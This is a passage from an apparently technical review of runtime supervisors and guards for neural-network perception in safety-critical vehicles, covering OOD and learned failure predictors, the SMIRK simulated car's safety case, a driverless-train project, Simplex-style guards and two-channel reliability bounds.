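| Strong noise | 82% | 0% | – | 87% | 89% |

In seven of the 15 tests, the OOD supervisor accepted at most 2% of the images. In six of the other eight, the answers it accepted were wrong more often than the network's answers without a supervisor, though the difference was negligible in one of the six. By contrast, the feature supervisor accepted 87% of the images under strong noise, and the network was wrong on 89% of those. The supervisor's blind spot would explain this if the noise mostly stopped the network from drawing boxes.

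Dario and colleagues argue that the high rejection rates are acceptable because such damage is rare. They suggest using the OOD supervisor first to remove plainly abnormal images before the feature supervisor checks the rest. They state that the availability of all three is still too low for a safety-critical system.

These figures may understate what supervisors can do, because the network was small, the standard for a correct answer was strict, and the supervisors were deliberately simple. The OOD supervisor checks each image property separately, so it cannot detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. The results are also limited because the images were synthetic and came from one source. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes an enlarged version of the same dataset, notes that studies of vision-based landing typically rely on proprietary data or a single simulator.

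### Stronger supervisors

The best recent result comes from training a supervisor on the network's mistakes. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran a person detector on about 58,000 photographs and labelled each one "unsafe" if the detector missed anybody. They then trained a supervisor to predict this label from the detector's internal values and those of DINO, a large general-purpose vision network. The supervisor treats disagreement between the two networks as a warning.

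On 2,693 new photographs, the detector alone found 64.3% of the people. When the supervisor rejected 5% of the safe photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that remained, a far larger improvement than in the runway experiment. With three ordinary OOD detectors at the same false-alarm rate, it found between 65.1% and 65.5%, barely above the 64.3% expected from random rejection.

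These results are per person and the runway measures are per image, so the results can't be fully converted. The availability cost is at most 5%, since only safe photographs contribute to it. The supervisor could reject many more photographs in total, because one missed person makes a photograph unsafe. It probably rejects many crowded scenes, which are also where it is most important for a car to detect people.

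Most of the improvement seems to come from combining the two networks' values and learning from labelled failures. When Zimmermann and colleagues replaced their measure of disagreement with an ordinary classifier, the detector still found 83.7% of the people. A supervisor trained on the same labels but given only DINO's values reached 69.1%.

The advantage shrank on unfamiliar images. With the threshold unchanged, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4% in bad weather. Across six unfamiliar styles, including bad weather, cartoons, sketches and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%, so the detector still missed about two thirds of the people in the images the supervisor accepted. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its results. The supervisor also has to run a second large network on every image, and Zimmermann and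 colleagues leave the delay this causes to future work.

Training a supervisor on the network's past failures does not always work. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained supervisors to predict a car detector's misses from the weather, the type of road, the time of day and simple measures of image quality. Two standard methods did no better than a supervisor that decided at random. Their own method, which produces rules that people can read, had a low availability cost of 1.4%, but it rejected only about 3% of the images. Of the answers it accepted, 41.0% were wrong, compared with 41.4% without the supervisor. Weather and lighting may not be enough to predict whether the detector will miss a particular car. Comparisons between the methods are unreliable, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every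 supervisor in the study, but the totals range from 40% to 47%.

Another approach is to check the network's answer against known facts. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to find a faulty signal. The network locates the four corners of a runway whose real dimensions are known. The system finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. It rejects the answer if the located and calculated corners differ too much given the network's stated uncertainty.

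Valentin and colleagues tested this check by shifting the network's answers as if it had placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The check clearly separated the shifted answers from the normal ones. They do not report how many of the network's natural errors it catches, and geometry limits how many it can. Four corners give eight coordinates, and six are needed to determine the aircraft's position and orientation, which leaves two for checking. If the corner errors match the view from some other possible position, the check does not detect them. They acknowledge that strongly correlated errors can go undetected in this way.

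A later system from the same laboratory also did well on a test that did not use natural mistakes. The supervisor in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* checks for 34 internal features that normally accompany a runway. It had an AUROC of 0.96 for detecting crops with all four runway corners out of view. On images that contained the runway, the network's typical error was 1.9 pixels, and the paper notes that errors above two pixels can put the estimated position off by hundreds of metres. The AUROC does not measure whether the supervisor can tell answers with such errors from accurate ones.

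### When a supervisor is worth having

Whether a supervisor helps depends on how much worse an accepted error is than a needless rejection. Suppose each accepted error costs $H$, each rejected correct answer costs $A$, and rejecting a wrong answer costs nothing. For the runway detector, the average cost per image is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{accept everything:}&\quad 0.202\,H\\
\text{use all three supervisors:}&\quad 0.105\,H + 0.311\,A\\
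\text{reject everything:}&\quad 0.798\,A.
\end{aligned}$$

The supervisors are worth using only if an accepted error is between about 3.2 and 4.6 times as bad as a needless rejection. Below that range, it is better to trust the network. Above it, it is better not to use the network, and this is the case for landing, where a wrong runway position is surely more than five times as bad as a needless rejection. The feature supervisor alone is worth using over a wider range, from about 1.7 to 4.5, because it rejects fewer correct answers for each error it catches.

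This range is higher for a better network. If the network erred once in 1,000 images and the three supervisors kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, they would be worth using only if an error were between about 810 and 1,170 times as bad as a needless rejection. With fewer errors to catch, false alarms make up a larger share of the rejections.

*RESCUE* (2026) measures this effect on robots controlled by large neural networks by comparing the cost of acting on a supervisor's alarms with the cost of never intervening. For the two strongest robot systems, no supervisor was shown to be cheaper than never intervening, although one came close. On deliberately weakened systems, which failed more often, one type of supervisor saved money in three of six tests, with the largest saving where 34% of attempts failed. When the fallback was a scripted recovery instead of stopping and resetting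 the robot, the extra cost fell by a factor of 3 to 13, but still no supervisor was shown to be cheaper than never intervening on the strongest systems.

In some systems a needless rejection is itself dangerous. Guerin and colleagues tested a supervisor for a drone that must choose an emergency landing site from a picture of a city, and the supervisor rejected 80.5% of the unsafe sites. When they scored where the drone would land, however, the supervisor reduced the hazard by only about a third. It sometimes rejected the only good site, which left the drone to come down by parachute wherever it was.

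They found a similar gap with a simulated car that brakes for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. When judged one image at a time, the car's supervisor caught three quarters of the detector's errors and reduced availability by 6.5%. Over 53 complete drives, it prevented only about four out of eight collisions and reduced the time the car spent moving by 80%. Each drive lasted up to 220 images, and a single alarm stopped the car permanently. If each image had an independent 6.5% chance of a false alarm, about half of the drives would end needlessly within the first ten images.

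## Simulated vehicles and a complete safety case

A car takes dozens of images of a pedestrian as it approaches, so its safety depends on how the network's errors are distributed across those images. Suppose two networks each miss the pedestrian in 3% of images. The first network's misses are scattered, so it detects the person again a tenth of a second later, when a car travelling at 15 metres per second has lost 1.5 metres of braking distance. The second network misses three pedestrians out of 100 in every image of them and always detects the rest. Both networks get the same score when tested on separate images, but the second is far more likely to cause a collision.

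Tests on separate images also leave out the fallback, which needs time to work. Closed-loop simulation includes the fallback, and the network's outputs steer or brake a simulated vehicle, which changes what its camera records next.

### How SMIRK decides to brake

Borg and colleagues' simulated car, SMIRK, is open source, and its images and safety case are public. It runs only in the ESI Pro-SiVIC driving simulator.

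A radar tracks objects ahead of the car. When the predicted time to collision with one of them drops below four seconds, the latest camera image goes to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, which draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian. The car does not brake if there is no box. Otherwise, the supervisor uses an anomaly detector to compare the contents of the box with the training data, then applies a short list of rules to reject implausible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes at full power.

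The anomaly detector is an autoencoder that reconstructs the contents of the box. Its anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction, and the supervisor rejects the detection if the score exceeds 0.004. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image, which worked for large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a single odd object on the road barely changed the score. They then switched to the boxes, but the scores were still unreliable at very short range, so the anomaly detector is off for anything closer than 10 metres.

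The supervisor runs only after a detection, so it can prevent braking but never cause it, and it cannot detect a pedestrian whom the detector missed. Its purpose is to prevent ghost braking. When it rejects a detection, the fallback is to leave the driver in control. SMIRK also applies the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so after one rejection it ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

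### From a hazard to a set of limits

The safety case follows the six stages of AMLAS and consists of 34 documents and other pieces of evidence. It starts from one system requirement, that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" requires the network to identify pedestrians in time, and the "only if" requires the supervisor to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

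Borg and colleagues then set numerical limits. They took the minimum of 93% correct detections from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it suited SMIRK. Earlier work by Henriksson and colleagues inspired the limits on misses and false detections. The four-second trigger came from an older braking system, and the team checked it against braking distances. They derived none of these limits from a tolerable accident rate.

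For the data stage, the simulator produced 4,928 scripted walks by eight human figures and 100 crossings by five geometric shapes, which stand in for objects that should not trigger braking. The team trained the detector on three of the figures and the cylinder. They held back a businesswoman, a child, a road worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final verification. Engineers who had not developed the network ran those tests.

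The supervisor's threshold of 0.004, chosen during the training stage, rejects roughly as many validation images as there are outliers among them. This rule produces as many false alarms as missed outliers, regardless of which mistake is more dangerous. The cylinder was the only outlier in the development data, and the published proportions imply that it appeared in about 60 validation images.

### What the supervisor gained and lost

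These are the verification results:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

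The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections, but with the supervisor, SMIRK stays within all four limits. False detections within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, while misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

The published counts imply that about 1,000 of the 208,884 images show a cube or a pyramid, and that the detector alone mistook the shape for a pedestrian in 456 of them. The supervisor rejected all 456, as it was designed to. The detector's rate of 0.21% is low only because nearly all the images show people, and it would be much higher on a road with more cubes and pyramids. Most of the remaining false detections are boxes that fit a real pedestrian badly, and braking for those would be correct.

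The supervisor discarded 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of one figure, the road worker. The anomaly detector had trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so his work clothes may be the reason. The three verification figures walked through the same scenarios, so about 30,700 of the images within 50 metres show him. The supervisor discarded correct detections of him in about 8% of those images, which is above the 7% limit. SMIRK meets the limit only as an average over the three figures. Borg and colleagues checked separately that SMIRK meets the limits for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but did not check the road worker separately.

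The detector's misses also tend to cluster. If misses within 80 metres were independent, about 2 in 100,000 sequences of five images would contain two or more. The measured share is about 75 times as high, and the supervisor raises that share to 2.3%. This meets the 3% limit used in the results, but SMIRK would fail the requirement as written, which allows only 1%.

For the deployment stage, the team ran the complete car through 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In the 25 original pedestrian scenarios, it always braked at the first image after the four-second trigger and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The detector made no error, but the car had too little time to stop and hardly slowed before the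 impact.

Four of the scenarios involved the road worker, and SMIRK braked for him in all eight runs, including repeats. Eight successes are weak evidence when a single rejection suppresses braking for the whole encounter. Even if the runs were independent and typical of real encounters, the zero-failure bound would allow a failure probability of about 31%.

### Measurement, judgement and assumption

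The detection rates are measurements, as are the position errors (at most 12.8 centimetres, against a limit of 50) and the processing time (at most 52 milliseconds per image, against a limit of 100). Other steps depend on judgement. A workshop rated the hazards, and reviewers inspected the requirements and the data specification. The team agreed after discussion that a box must overlap the true one by half to count as correct. They chose the 10-metre cut-off by comparing plots for four distances.

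The safety case's argument for deployment includes the claim that SMIRK sufficiently monitors erroneous inputs and outputs, with the anomaly detector cited as support. This can be true only of false detections, because a missed pedestrian never reaches the anomaly detector. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a process for building supervisors in which a rejection can also prompt developers to reconsider the safety case. A supervisor like SMIRK's would not issue a rejection after a miss, so developers would get no such prompt.

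SMIRK's operating domain is very narrow. It drives on country roads in clear daylight with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature. The simulator contains only what somebody has scripted, so the detector and its supervisor have never processed a dog, a road sign or a plastic bag.

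The safety case also assumes that earlier work under ISO 26262 and a companion standard defined the safety requirements correctly. It covers only the pedestrian-recognition component, so it does not establish that the brakes, the radar or the computer comply with ISO 26262. The code is in Python, which Borg and colleagues acknowledge is not ideal for safety-critical software. They conclude that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe within its domain. That conclusion depends on the assumed requirements being correct, and it applies to a simulator. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, call the argument huge even for such a restricted domain and say it is still unclear whether it is complete and detailed enough.

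### Predicting a failure before it happens

SMIRK's supervisor checks a detection when the car is already about to brake. A supervisor that detected problems earlier would leave more time for the fallback. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) presents such a supervisor, SelfOracle, for networks that steer a car using images from its front camera. SelfOracle also uses an autoencoder, but it tracks the reconstruction error over successive images. It fits a probability distribution to these errors and uses it to decide when confidence is too low.

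The researchers modified Udacity's driving simulator so that night, rain or snow could set in during a drive. They collected 765 labelled episodes in which the car crashed or left the road. SelfOracle had a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. It scored twice as high as DeepRoad, an earlier input-validation method, on a measure that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

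At one decision per second, a 1% false-alarm rate would still mean a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. Gradually worsening weather is also an easy test of early warning, because the images can become unfamiliar well before the car leaves the road, whereas there is no such warning when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) notes that SelfOracle has no access to the driving network's internal values. The two share only their training images, so SelfOracle may miss errors the network makes on familiar images. A later method, ThirdEye, uses internal information in the form of heatmaps computed from the driving network. According to the paper, the heatmaps take so much extra processing that they may not be usable in a moving car. The paper proposes using the network's own uncertainty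 instead.

### Retraining the network behind a fixed guard

A supervisor can also become less effective without changing. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, paired a neural network trained to drive with a conventional guard. The guard uses lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, to track objects ahead of the car. It brakes when an object's distance and relative speed leave the car too little room to stop.

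They saved five successive versions of the network during training and sent each one on the same 2,400 trips through a simulated city, without the guard, until it crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recorded trips with the guard running. In the last two seconds before a crash, an alert could apply the brakes. Two seconds was enough to detect the hazard, react and stop from the car's top speed of 50 km/h. Any earlier alert counted as a false alarm and had no effect, because braking early would have changed the trip and might have prevented the crash.

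The guard prevented 76% of the first version's crashes in the lightest traffic, but only 57% of the fifth version's. The clearest comparison is between the second and fifth versions, which were the two safest without the guard:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without guard | Share of crashes prevented by guard | Crashes per km with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
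| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every traffic level, further training made the network safer but the guarded car less safe. In normal traffic, the increase in the guarded car's crashes was small enough to be chance, but with twice as many vehicles, the guarded car crashed 18% more often than it had before the further training.

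For example, suppose a network causes 80 easy hazards, of which the guard stops 90%, and 20 hard ones, of which it stops 20%. The guard prevents 76 of the 100 crashes, and 24 remain. After further training, the network causes 20 easy hazards and 30 hard ones. It now causes half as many hazards, but the guard prevents only 24 of the 50 crashes, and 26 remain. If the number of hard hazards had stayed at 20, the guard would still have prevented a smaller share of crashes than before, but only 18 would have remained. When training reduces the total number of hazards, the car becomes less safe only if the hard ones become more common.

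A developer who measures the guard's miss rate once and multiplies it by the hazard rate of each new network can therefore underestimate the crash rate. Averaged over the four traffic levels, this calculation would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate by 39%. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must test the network and the guard together after every change to the network. This requirement applies to a conventional guard as much as to a learned supervisor.

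The study shows that the effect can occur but doesn't measure how common it is. The simulated cars crashed every few kilometres, and a mature network might change in other ways as it learns. The simulation also treated false alarms as harmless. The guard raised them in 0.4% to 1% of time steps, which at ten steps a second averages one every 10 to 25 seconds. On a real road, some of these would cause another driver to hit the car from behind.

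### A driverless train

The German research project safe.trAIn built a safety argument for a driverless regional train that must detect obstacles on the track. The train was never in service. DIN's *safe.trAIn*, a project page from the German standards institute, describes a system that the partners developed as a concept and validated virtually. The institute's final report, *Safe.trAIn* (Reinel, Beier and colleagues, 2025), describes a virtual test field for simulating realistic scenarios and evaluating the network's robustness.

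AMLAS organises a safety case around the stages of development, whereas safe.trAIn organised its case around the known weaknesses of machine learning. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) sets out the method, in which developers list these weaknesses and gather evidence that none still threatens safety. Zeller and Schnitzer discuss 22 weaknesses for the train, from inaccurate labels to changes in the data after deployment. Developers turn each one into checkable requirements, usually with a threshold. Setting the thresholds takes expert judgement, because nobody can say exactly how much a given weakness affects the safety of the whole train.

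Runtime supervision is a central part of the argument. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, list five pillars on which it rests, and one is monitoring during operation with methods such as OOD detection. It is also where the evidence is weakest. Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four of the weaknesses, and three of those four call for a supervisor:

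- Unreliability in rare situations requires a dependable way to recognise scenarios that were not in the training data.
- Uncertainty in the network's answers requires reliable monitoring during operation, which the project did not address.
- Drift in the data requires a supervisor that notices changes in the inputs or a fall in performance. Methods exist, but the project had not applied them to the train.

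The project produced new detection methods. Fraunhofer IKS's *safe train ai as train conductor on regional railways* describes one, PROWL, which looks for objects outside the defined operating conditions without needing labelled examples of them. A safety case would also need evidence of how often such a method misses an object.

The fourth unresolved weakness is the gap between synthetic and real images, which affects how developers could test the train. According to Thomas and Conrad, safe.trAIn considered a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate target. By the zero-failure bound, about 300 independent obstacle encounters without a failure would be enough to support that target. But trains seldom meet obstacles, so most of the 300 would have to be staged or simulated. Simulated encounters count as evidence only if the network performs the same on real images, and the project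 could not show that it does.

The target is also open to dispute. It could require the train to be as safe as a human driver, but estimates of human performance differ widely. Thomas and Conrad describe an assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours as simplistic, and it would set a demanding standard. They also cite an analysis of railway accidents which found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they have little chance to detect the obstacle and react in time. A perception system could therefore detect far more obstacles than a driver but prevent few additional collisions if it detects them too late for the train to stop.

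## Proofs for guarded systems and the problem of shared failures

The safety cases for SMIRK and the driverless train both depend on how well a network performs. In some systems, a conventional guard can always take over in time, so engineers can prove the system safe whatever the network does.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises it and extends it to cars. An untrusted controller, which may contain neural networks, runs the system most of the time. A guard monitors the system's state and switches control between this controller and a simpler fallback. Engineers verify the guard and the fallback but not the untrusted controller.

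The guard has to act while recovery is still possible. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system safe from that point on. At each check, the guard computes every state the system could reach under the untrusted controller before the next check. If all of them are recoverable, the untrusted controller stays in control. Otherwise the fallback takes over at once, while the current state is still recoverable. A system that starts in a recoverable state therefore always stays in one, even if the untrusted controller's commands are not sensible.

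Zheng and colleagues describe methods that calculate the reachable states while the system runs. They also describe shielding, in which the guard rejects or alters a single unsafe command and leaves the untrusted controller in charge.

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) lists what a developer has to show when older control software serves as the fallback for a new AI controller. The guard must detect trouble and hand over control before the system becomes unsafe, and the older software must be able to keep it safe from then on. The developer must also show that neither the AI nor the guard can stop the older software from doing its job. Developers can easily overlook this last requirement because it concerns shared computers, memory and wiring more than control theory.

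### A drone that cannot leave its airspace

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that counts as safe while it stays inside a "geofence", a specified portion of airspace. A neural network flies the drone, a conventional navigation system checks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can override the network.

Suppose the drone flies at a speed $v$ of at most 20 metres per second. The guard and the motors need up to $t = 0.5$ seconds to respond, including the time between checks. The fallback slows the drone by at least $a = 4$ m/s², and the measured position is never wrong by more than $e = 5$ metres. The network may stay in charge only while the measured distance to the fence satisfies

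$$d > vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e = 10 + 50 + 5 = 65 \text{ metres}.$$

The network can then command full speed towards the fence, and the drone will still stop inside it. The proof takes a few lines, but it assumes a good deal:

- The drone starts inside the fence with enough room to stop.
- The speed limit and the braking figure hold in any wind. If a tailwind halved the braking, the drone would need 100 metres to stop and could cross the fence by 50 metres.
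- The position error stays below 5 metres, even when satellite signals are weak or somebody is jamming them.
- The network cannot delay the guard, change its data or block its commands.
- The battery, motors and navigation hardware work, or other redundancy covers their failure.
- Staying inside the fence is enough. The proof does not cover a collision with another aircraft inside it.

Engineers can check each of these by ordinary means. None of them concerns the network's accuracy, so the developer can retrain the network without repeating the proof. Winther and Fredriksen argue that the network could even continue learning in flight. Terrosi and colleagues' conventional guard became less effective as the network behind it improved. It could stop only some kinds of crash, so its success rate depended on which kinds the network caused. The drone's guard does not have this problem, because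 it covers every way of reaching the fence.

If a bad network keeps steering a drone toward the fence, the fallback will keep interrupting the flight. Winther and Fredriksen therefore regard AI in a guarded system as more often a reliability problem than a safety problem. This holds for a drone that can safely hover, but less well for a car in fast traffic, where an unexpected stop is dangerous.

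Designers can sometimes change the task to make a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track, so it no longer needs sophisticated perception. Winther and Fredriksen propose keeping cars in lane with sensors that follow a cable under the road. The proof would then apply only to roads where the cable is installed.

### A channel that may be perfect

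Engineers can make mistakes in a proof or prove the wrong thing. *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2010) shows how to use the degree of doubt about a proof to bound the failure rate of the whole system.

Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and its developers had to show that it would fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

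Let $p_A$ be the probability that the main channel, A, fails on a random demand. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The reactor stays on when it should shut down only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This gives

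$$P(\text{system fails}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B.$$

The multiplication is valid because B is either perfect or imperfect on all demands alike, and seeing A fail on a particular demand gives no information about which it is. One can picture $p_B$ as the share of faulty versions among all the versions of B that comparable teams might have built with the same methods.

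In the drone, channel B consists of the guard, the switch and the fallback, since a fault in any of them could defeat the protection. Suppose the network heads out of its airspace on one flight in 100, and engineers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that channel B contains a fault. The chance that the drone leaves its airspace on a given flight because of a design fault is then at most 1 in 100,000. Hardware failures would add to this figure.

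The evidence for a small $p_B$ is a precise specification, a machine-checked proof that the software meets it, and testing without failure. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection, and the developer has to replace the channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider a $p_B$ of about 1 in 1,000 achievable. They attribute most of that probability to errors in the formal specification and to gaps between the verified model and the running program, and only about a tenth of it to bugs in the proof-checking tools. Errors in specifications are common. When researchers used software to analyse a number of specifications written without such checks, most had flaws.

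Nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and the doubts about them may be linked. If the engineers have misunderstood when a reactor needs to shut down, both channels may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate term, $C$, and assume that the system always fails if one of them proves justified:

$$P(\text{system fails}) \le C + P_A \times P_B,$$

where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the assessor's best estimates. With $C = 10^{-5}$ and both estimates at $10^{-3}$, the bound is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Making both channels ten times better lowers it only to about $1.001 \times 10^{-5}$, because almost all of it now comes from $C$. Guidance for British nuclear plants recommends claiming no less than $10^{-5}$ for shared causes. An aircraft maker who wanted to claim $10^{-9}$ in this way would have to justify a $C$ ten thousand times smaller. Littlewood and Rushby leave open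 whether this is a weakness of their method or a reason to distrust such claims in general.

Adding a channel also adds false alarms, because either channel can shut the reactor down. False alarms can happen at any moment, whereas a channel can miss a demand only when one occurs. A developer therefore needs evidence that channel B is also free of faults that trigger it needlessly. This evidence matters even more for a car, where ghost braking is a hazard.

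A learned supervisor does not lower this bound. It certainly accepts some wrong answers, so $p_B$ is 1 and the bound is $p_A$, the failure rate of the network alone. The supervisor may well prevent many accidents, but showing how many requires a different argument.

### Why two failure rates do not multiply

The alternative is to give the supervisor its own failure rate. Suppose two networks detect pedestrians, either can apply the brakes, and each misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters ($10^{-4} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-8}$). Bloomfield and Rushby use the same figures and call the calculation simplistic.

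But some pedestrians are harder to see than others. Suppose 99% of encounters are easy and neither network ever fails on them. The other 1% are hard, perhaps because the person is crouching in shadow, and each network misses one in 100 of those. Each network still fails once in 10,000 encounters overall. But if one of them has just missed somebody, the encounter must be a hard one, and the other network has a 1 in 100 chance of missing the same person. Both fail at a rate of $10^{-4} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-6}$, 100 times the first estimate.

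In this example the two networks have nothing in common except the road. Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula,

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B),$$

where $p_B$ is now a failure rate, and $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the chances that each channel fails on a particular demand. The covariance is positive when the same demands tend to be hard for both. Here it is $9.9 \times 10^{-7}$, or nearly all of the total. Networks that share training images, labelling mistakes or a camera may do worse. If one in ten of the first network's misses also defeated the second, the joint rate would be $10^{-5}$.

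The possibly perfect channel avoids this problem because a perfect guard handles the hard demands too. With two learned channels, the developer has to measure the overlap, which is possible only on demands where the first network fails. Showing that the second network misses at most one in 100 of those takes about 300 failures of the first network, all caught by the second, and collecting that many takes about three million encounters. Supporting the original figure of $10^{-8}$ would take about 300 million encounters, the same number as testing the pair as a black box.

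### When the guard sees what the network sees

The drone's guard reads the drone's position from a navigation system, but a car's guard needs the positions of pedestrians, which usually come from a neural network.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides a self-driving car into a perception system, which builds a model of the surroundings, and an action system, which decides what to do. Engineers can build a conventional guard that simulates each proposed action against the model and rejects dangerous ones. They can also prove that this guard works, but only relative to the model. If the perception system leaves out a pedestrian, the action system may plan a path through that person, and the guard will approve it. Zheng and colleagues likewise note that the reasoning can be formally correct about a world that differs from the real one.

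Suppose that in 10,000 encounters, perception misses ten pedestrians and the action system makes a dangerous choice about ten others whom perception did find. A perfect action guard prevents the ten dangerous choices but doesn't help with the ten misses, because every perception failure also defeats the guard.

For this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby separate two classes of system. In an *assuredly guarded* system, the guards use no AI, either to perceive the world or to choose actions, and engineers can assure them by conventional means. In an *unassuredly guarded* system, the guards themselves depend on AI, typically for perception. They work through a series of designs:

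| Design | Can engineers assure it? |
|---|---|
| AI perception and action with no guard | No |
| The same with a conventional backup that has its own simple sensing | Yes, for hazards that the backup can detect and handle |
| A conventional action guard that uses the AI's model of the world | No |
| That action guard plus the conventional backup | Yes, because of the backup |
| An action guard with a separate AI model of the world | No, unless something compares the two models |
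| Several different AI perception systems that build one shared model | Weakly |
| The shared model, an action guard and the conventional backup | Yes, and the backup should have to act less often |

Every design with a plain "yes" has a conventional backup. In a car, the backup could be emergency braking that uses radar and simple control laws. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers could strongly assure such a system for a narrow purpose, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. But the system may brake for a harmless object, or brake hard when slowing earlier would have been enough, and the car behind may then hit the braking car. It also protects against only some kinds of crash. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency braking helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions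 at intersections.

However, they also argue that a small set of simple guards might be enough if engineers could show that the guards always trigger the right response. Crashes have many causes, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve. To reduce false alarms, the car could carry several backups, each for a narrow set of conditions such as city traffic or highway driving, and switch between them. The component that recognises the current conditions would then need assurance too.

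A learned supervisor can be useful in such a design even if the safety proof does not depend on it. Nuclear plants often have a limitation system between the normal controls and the emergency shutdown. It corrects many problems early, so the disruptive shutdown is rarely necessary. Suppose a car's driving network creates a dangerous situation every 100 hours and a learned supervisor smoothly resolves nine in ten of them. The emergency brakes then have to act every 1,000 hours instead of every 100. If the supervisor resolved all of about 30 dangerous situations in a test, that would support the claim that it misses no more than one in ten. Such a test is realistic because the claim is about how often the car brakes hard, and the emergency brakes still provide the safety assurance.

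The layers have to be compatible. The driving network may recognise a cardboard box and plan to drive over it, while the radar detects only an obstruction and triggers hard braking. A supervisor between the two could have moved the car into another lane as a precaution.

### Whether a second network helps

In 2019, Henriksson and colleagues asked whether using one deep network to supervise another gains anything from a safety perspective. They called this a catch-22, but noted that safety engineers commonly use two independently built components for the same job, and recommended exploring every option.

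The record of diverse software is fairly encouraging. Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus flight-control systems using it had flown for a very large number of hours with apparently no critical failure. Controlled experiments showed that separately written programs do not fail independently, but that adding a second program can still help considerably on average. Estimating how much it helps in a particular system remains an unsolved problem. Bloomfield and Rushby see the same pattern in perception, where combinations of networks are more reliable than their members, but nobody can feasibly validate that the members fail independently. They add that difficult cases on the road do not seem to become rarer as developers collect more of them.

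If either of two networks can apply the brakes, the pair cannot miss more pedestrians than the better of the two, even if their failures are not independent. Suppose the driving network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the second network misses one in 100,000. Even if the driving network also misses everyone the second one misses, the pair fails only once in 100,000 encounters. This is a tenth of the driving network's miss rate, but the developer can prove no lower rate than tests of the second network show. The guarantee also requires the second network to look for pedestrians itself. SMIRK's anomaly detector would not qualify because it examines only what the first network has found.

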